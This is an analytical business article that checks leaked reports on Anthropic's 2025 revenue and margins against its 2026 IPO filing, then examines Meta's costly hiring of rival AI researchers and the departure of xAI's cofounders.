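Anthropic was already a PBC and did not need Microsoft's permission to issue shares, so the leaks about it mostly concerned growth. In March 2025 The Information reported that its annualized revenue had risen from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $1.4 billion, or more than $115 million a month. Anthropic's base case for 2025 was $2 billion in revenue, and its optimistic case was $4 billion. The reporters thought it would pass $2 billion at its current rate of growth but would have to grow much faster to reach $4 billion.

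Anthropic's revenue growth sped up. Reuters' sources put annualized revenue at $3 billion in May, and The Information reported at the start of July that it had passed $4 billion. Its reporters Palazzolo and Efrati wrote that the optimistic case now looked "well within sight". By the end of the year the figure was roughly $9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn*.

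Anthropic (2025) confirmed part of this sequence in September, when it announced a $13 billion funding round. It reported a revenue run rate of about $1 billion at the start of the year and over $5 billion in August. Claude Code, a programming tool it had fully launched in May, already accounted for more than $500 million of that.

### What Anthropic's filing confirmed

Anthropic first made its accounts public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue for the first half of 2025 was $1.163 billion, including $787 million in the second quarter. A week after the filing, Anthropic added third-quarter results, which included revenue of $1.4 billion for the same quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and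 costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research profile that draws on the amended filing, gives revenue of $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025, which implies $1.382 billion in the third quarter and $2.040 billion in the fourth.

| Quarter of 2025 | Recognized revenue | Yearly pace (quarter × 4) | Run rates given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $376 million | $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion in early March |
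| Second | $787 million | $3.1 billion | $3 billion in May, $4 billion by early July |
| Third | $1.38 billion | $5.5 billion | Over $5 billion in August |
| Fourth | $2.04 billion | $8.2 billion | About $9 billion at the end of the year |

The leaked run rates fit these accounts well. A quarter's revenue reflects the average pace over three months, so for a growing company it implies a lower run rate than the final month's. If Anthropic took in about $100 million in January and $117 million in February, as the March report implies, then March must have brought in about $160 million, or $1.9 billion annualized. If the run rate then rose to $4 billion by the end of June, it would have averaged about $3 billion over the quarter, close to the filed figure of $3.1 billion.

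In August 2026, Bloomberg saw leaked investor documents that put Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2025 at $787 million, according to Fortune (2026). The filing later gave the same figure.

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was more than twice its base-case projection of $2 billion and about 15% above its optimistic one. Almost three-quarters of it came in the second half of the year, and fourth-quarter revenue alone slightly exceeded $2 billion. The Information's cautious assessment in March was reasonable given the growth it could see then, and its more confident assessment in July was right.

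In its July article, The Information also urged readers to take seriously the two companies' optimistic projections of $85 billion in combined revenue for 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone recognized $17 billion in revenue, a yearly pace of $68 billion.

Anthropic's year-end run rates were much higher than its annual sales. It ended 2024 with a run rate of $1 billion after selling $386 million worth of services that year. It ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion after recognizing about half that much revenue during the year.

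### Margins and losses

The Information reported in 2026 that Anthropic's gross margin had improved from minus 94% in 2024 to 40% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's revenue surge reportedly fuels talk of trillion-dollar valuation*. For every dollar of sales, a company spends $1.94 on providing its service at the 2024 margin and 60 cents at the 2025 margin. Given Anthropic's 2025 revenue, its spending on providing the service that year would be about $2.75 billion.

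Its total bill for computing and infrastructure that year was much larger, at $7.33 billion, or 160% of revenue. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, takes that number from Reuters' report on a draft of the filing. Both figures can be correct, because Anthropic also needs computers to develop new models. Sacra points out that the reported compute expense covers more than answering customers' requests, so it does not establish a gross margin. The 40% is plausible, but it still depends on The Information's reporting.

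Anthropic's operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025. The net loss of $42 billion attracted more attention, but about $34 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of financing that could convert into shares.

The draft filing also supported a concern that The Information had raised the previous summer. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, Dina reports, and Reuters did not name them. In July 2025 The Information had described how much Anthropic benefited from the growth of Cursor, whose coding tool used Claude. Cursor was trying to reduce its dependence on Anthropic's models to improve its margins, while Anthropic was promoting Claude Code, which competed directly with Cursor.

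### Why the two companies' sales are hard to compare

OpenAI recognized almost three times as much revenue as Anthropic in 2025. By the following summer, Anthropic appeared to be ahead. Its annualized revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, while the latest figure for OpenAI was $40 billion. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* warned that the companies may measure revenue differently.

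No accounting rule defines a run rate, so a company can base one on a single very good week of sales. According to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, complained before the filing that Anthropic's numbers were "all over the place" and that outsiders didn't know how the company tracked them.

In mid-2025 nearly all of OpenAI's revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, which customers tend to renew each month. Anthropic earned most of its money from developers who paid by usage, and usage still supplied 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. One busy month can therefore raise Anthropic's run rate more easily than OpenAI's, and a quiet month or a price cut can lower it.

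The largest known difference is in how the companies count sales through cloud providers. Anthropic counts everything the customer spends and treats the provider's cut as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share, according to a Goldman Sachs explanation cited in 赵's article *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* on a Chinese financial news site. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue, but under OpenAI's method it would record $80.

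Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If these companies kept 20% of such sales, OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's $65 billion run rate by about $6.5 billion. They would have to keep more than three-quarters of those sales for the run rate to fall to OpenAI's $40 billion.

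## Meta's hiring of rival researchers and the departures from xAI

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some of its rivals' researchers as much as its own top executives earn. The Information reported early and accurately on whom Meta hired, but what Meta paid them is much less certain. xAI, meanwhile, lost every cofounder except Musk in less than two years. The Information published its fullest account of those departures in 2026.

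### Why Meta began recruiting

Meta had struggled to keep researchers for some time. *Meta Pursues AI Talent With Quick Offers, Emails From Zuckerberg* (Huang, 2024), an exclusive The Information published on March 25, 2024, described unusual measures to replace those who left. Meta had offered jobs to people at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, without interviewing them, according to two people told about the offers. Zuckerberg was emailing candidates himself. At least seven of the 14 researchers credited on Meta's paper about the first Llama large language model had already left. Meta's top researchers earned around $1 million to $2 million a year, while OpenAI's recruiters were promising some Google researchers $5 million to $10 million.

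The poor reception of Llama 4 in April 2025 made the problem urgent. Goldman (2025) reported in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that critics complained of a rushed release and possibly inflated test scores. Meta repeatedly delayed the largest version. Unlike OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, it also had no "reasoning" model, the kind that works through a problem in steps before answering. Fortune (2025) reported that Zuckerberg tried to buy two AI startups, Safe Superintelligence and Perplexity, but both turned him down.

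In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies labeled data for training AI models, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had used similar arrangements to hire the leaders of startups. Goldman explains that antitrust regulators find these deals harder to block than outright acquisitions. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, joined Wang, and Zuckerberg began contacting researchers directly.

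### Who joined

The first well-known recruits from OpenAI were Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had opened its Zurich office. Beyer announced their move on June 26. Two days later The Information reported that Meta was hiring four more OpenAI researchers: Shengjia Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren. The story cited one person familiar with their hiring.

Bloomberg reported the same news that afternoon from its own unnamed sources, and its article, republished by Fortune, credited The Information with reporting it first. Zuckerberg confirmed the four hires on Monday, June 30, in a staff memo that listed them among 11 new researchers. He also used the memo to announce Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division that would contain all of Meta's AI teams, with Wang in charge and Friedman running products and applied research.

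According to the memo, which Fortune published in full, all four had helped create OpenAI's o3 or o4-mini. These were reasoning models, which Meta lacked. Fortune (2025) reported that in late July Zuckerberg made Zhao the division's chief scientist.

A few days after the memo, The Information reported that Meta had hired two executives and 14 researchers, mostly from OpenAI. Zuckerberg had named 11 researchers: seven from OpenAI, two from Google, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice AI startup. The three from Zurich were not on his list and probably account for the difference.

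### What Meta offered them

The most repeated pay figure came from OpenAI, a competitor of Meta. On June 17, Altman claimed on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses as high as $100 million, with even larger yearly pay, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). His source for the number is unclear. Publicizing it helped OpenAI, because a researcher with a smaller offer from Meta might feel underpaid. When someone on X suggested this was Altman's purpose, Beyer agreed that it was "a brilliant move".

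*$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, Siegler's post on the technology blog Spyglass, compared Altman's words with reports in The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The Information. The reporters' own sources described large packages, although one Times article repeated the $100 million bonuses as fact. The Decoder (2025) summarized higher figures that Wired published at the start of July. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Bloomberg reported a pay figure for one recruit, Ruoming Pang, who had led the team building Apple's AI models.

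| Who made the claim | Amount | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 17 | $100 million signing bonuses, plus more than that in yearly pay | None |
| The New York Times, late June | At least one offer as high as $100 million | Two people with knowledge of the matter |
| The Information, late June | Eight-figure cash bonuses, plus eight figures in stock each year | A researcher whose friends had received offers |
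| The Information, early July | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the recruits as a group | The reporters' estimate |
| Wired, early July | Up to $300 million over four years, with over $100 million in the first | Several people with direct knowledge |
| Bloomberg, July | $200 million over several years for Pang | People with knowledge of the matter |

Many of these claims are compatible because the same offer can be reported as different amounts. Suppose a researcher is offered $20 million in cash for joining and $20 million in stock in each of the next four years. A reporter could accurately call that a $20 million bonus, a $40 million first year or a $100 million package. Bloomberg's reporting on Pang is an example. Its first story, which Fortune (2025) republished on July 7, valued the offer at tens of millions of dollars a year. The later figure of $200 million would be $50 million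 a year if it covered four years.

A true signing bonus of $100 million would give Meta little hold on researchers, who would keep the money whether or not they stayed. Bloomberg instead described packages of salary, bonus and stock. The stock was usually tied to performance and sometimes took more than four years to vest, or become the employee's property, so anyone who left early could lose the unvested stock. But Wired reported that some offers included stock that vested immediately, which is close to a bonus in practice.

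Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees at a meeting that Altman was "being dishonest", according to a leaked account in The Verge that Siegler quotes. Bosworth objected that only a few people were getting such offers and that the sum was not a sign-on bonus, but he did not deny that some packages were worth $100 million. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, went further and called Wired's statements about the pay false.

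Gerut (2025) reported in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* that Beyer dismissed the figure as "fake news", but was talking about his own move and that of his two colleagues. In June, Altman had described giant offers to "a lot of people", but by August he told CNBC that such pay was going to "a very small number of people" (Fortune, 2025).

There is good evidence that Meta offered a few people $100 million or more over several years. Several newsrooms reported this from their own sources, and Bosworth assumed it in his complaint. There is little evidence beyond Altman's word for signing bonuses of that size.

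The largest packages were probably not typical. The Information estimated that the 14 researchers together cost "hundreds of millions" of dollars. Even if that meant $900 million, they would average about $64 million each. Two weeks later, The Information joked in the same column about "the $100 million pay packages", as if they were the standard offer. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, none of the ten people who had left OpenAI were offered $300 million.

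For comparison, Meta's securities filings show that its best-paid executive in 2024, chief operating officer Javier Olivan, received $25.5 million, according to Gerut, or roughly $100 million over four years at the same rate. The median employee received $417,400. The filings give individual pay only for a few top executives, so outsiders cannot check the researchers' packages as they later checked Anthropic's revenue.

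Much of the money was also in Meta stock, whose price could fall. This was particularly true of the largest reported offer. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites The Wall Street Journal's figure for that offer of as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years.

### Lessin's interview with Zuckerberg

In mid-July Zuckerberg was the first guest on TITV, The Information's new video show. Lessin, whose friendship with him critics had long questioned, asked about both awkward subjects, Llama 4 and pay, but got little new information about either. When she asked whether he had felt behind after Llama 4, he answered that the field kept moving faster than Meta expected. In *Meta's AI Relativity Theory*, Siegler treated this as an evasion.

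In *Inside Zuckerberg's AI Playbook*, a transcript of the conversation, Lessin (2025) also asked whether reports of $100 million or $200 million packages were accurate. Zuckerberg replied that "a lot of the specifics" were wrong but did not correct any, and Lessin did not ask which ones he meant.

He explained that Meta was willing to pay so much because he wanted only "50 or 70" top researchers, and thought their pay was small compared with what Meta was spending on computers. Paying 70 people $100 million each would cost $7 billion, about a tenth of the $64 billion to $72 billion Meta planned to spend on data centers in 2025 alone.

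Zuckerberg also thought reporters had paid too little attention to computing power as a reason to join Meta. He told Lessin that recruits used to ask how many people they would manage, but now wanted few subordinates and "the most GPUs", the chips used to train AI models. Zuckerberg had an interest in playing down money while he was recruiting, but researchers do need chips for their experiments, and The Information noted that OpenAI sometimes ran short of them.

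### OpenAI's response and Meta's own losses

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees in a memo that executives were "recalibrating" pay and looking for other ways to reward their most valued staff. The Information reported that OpenAI's stock-based compensation had already grown more than fivefold in 2024 to $4.4 billion, more than its revenue that year.

Some researchers stayed for reasons other than a higher salary. One person at OpenAI who turned Zuckerberg down told The Information that many early employees were already financially independent, and that a $25 million offer would be worth half as much after tax. The person's stake in OpenAI had gained greatly in value, which gave them a financial reason to stay in addition to loyalty.

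Meta soon had departures too. In August 2025, Wired reported that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight had returned to OpenAI after less than a month, according to The Decoder (2025). The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that a Meta spokesperson confirmed Knight had left TBD Lab, the small team inside the division that was supposed to build its most advanced models, but said that Verma had never started there. Another recruit, Rishabh Agarwal, had not started in the lab either.

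Pang's exit was a larger loss because he oversaw the division's AI infrastructure. He left for OpenAI about seven months after joining Meta. According to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*, The Information first reported the move, citing an OpenAI spokesperson. That was a firmer source than most of its hiring stories had. Pang probably gave up a large part of his reported $200 million, unless most of it was paid up front.

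### What the new division released

Zuckerberg's memo had set a goal of matching the best models available "in the next year or so". On April 8, 2026, a little over nine months later, the division released its first model, a reasoning model described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. An improved version followed on July 9, the same week as an image generator, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*.

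That July, the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz wrote that Meta had struggled to build its own frontier model. Bosworth told him that Meta was renting models from some of its competitors.

In October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two of the division's most capable models and claimed state-of-the-art results on personal and professional tasks that an AI agent carries out for a user. In November the division added Muse Ember, a small model for routine work such as reading long documents. It matched the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a general index of ability at about a third of the cost, according to Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026). Meta was also spending heavily on data centers throughout this period, so the models alone do not show how much of the improvement came from the new researchers.

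### xAI in 2025

Musk formed xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023 with 11 cofounders. One of them, Kyle Kosic, left for OpenAI in 2024. Two more quit in 2025. Christian Szegedy, a mathematician, left to research superintelligence elsewhere, and Igor Babuschkin left in August to start a venture capital firm, according to PCMag's *Elon Musk's xAI Is Having Trouble Holding on to Cofounders*. PCMag dates Szegedy's exit to February, but The Information put it in May. xAI also lost its general counsel, Robert Keele, and its finance chief, Mike Liberatore, in 2025.

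The week Babuschkin left, The Information published an exclusive about xAI's staff that focused on hiring, despite the two cofounders' exits. The reporter, Theo Wayt, used employees' profiles and posts on LinkedIn and X to count at least 40 people whom xAI had hired from Google since 2023. At least 19 of them were researchers and engineers who had joined in 2025. One person with direct knowledge of the company said xAI had also recruited aggressively from Meta, Amazon and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

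The count is a minimum because some employees have no public profile, but anyone could repeat it without relying on an unnamed source. It showed that xAI could still attract experienced people in 2025. Wayt did not estimate how many had left, so the count does not measure the growth or turnover of xAI's research staff.

### After SpaceX bought the company

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026. Within days two more cofounders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced that they were leaving, bringing the departures to half of the 12-person founding team. At least six other researchers had left in the previous few weeks, according to public posts collected in *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026).

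The Information had reported a week earlier that Musk was dissatisfied with progress on Grok. Wayt predicted that more senior people would follow Wu and Ba. Guodong Zhang, the cofounder in charge of image generation, left on March 12, and by late March Musk was the only founder remaining.

The people who left gave few reasons in public. Wu wrote that it was "time for my next chapter", and Ba thanked Musk and said he wanted to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture". These posts show who left and when, but little about working conditions. Departing founders have an incentive to be polite, especially if they still hold shares.

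Former employees who spoke anonymously were blunter. According to Briefly's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, which summarizes reporting by The Verge, they described tensions over safety before a restructuring and a feeling that xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase". They may be resentful, and a few of them cannot speak for the whole company. Their accounts could explain some of the exits, but neither Wu nor Ba connected his own decision to safety in his public writing.

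Musk supported the complaint that xAI was behind. On the day Zhang left, he wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). A chief executive has little reason to invent such an admission, though it also shifted some blame onto the people who had just left. The rebuilding included new hires. The Information reported that xAI had recruited two employees of Cursor, the coding company, and Musk said he was rereading rejected job applications for promising candidates, according to Fortune (2026).

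The Information later reported, citing several people with knowledge of the moves, that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on the Grok models had left since SpaceX bought xAI, in addition to the cofounders. The total includes layoffs and firings as well as resignations, so it is a poor measure of how many people wanted to leave. The Information also reported that Meta and Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, had each hired some of them.
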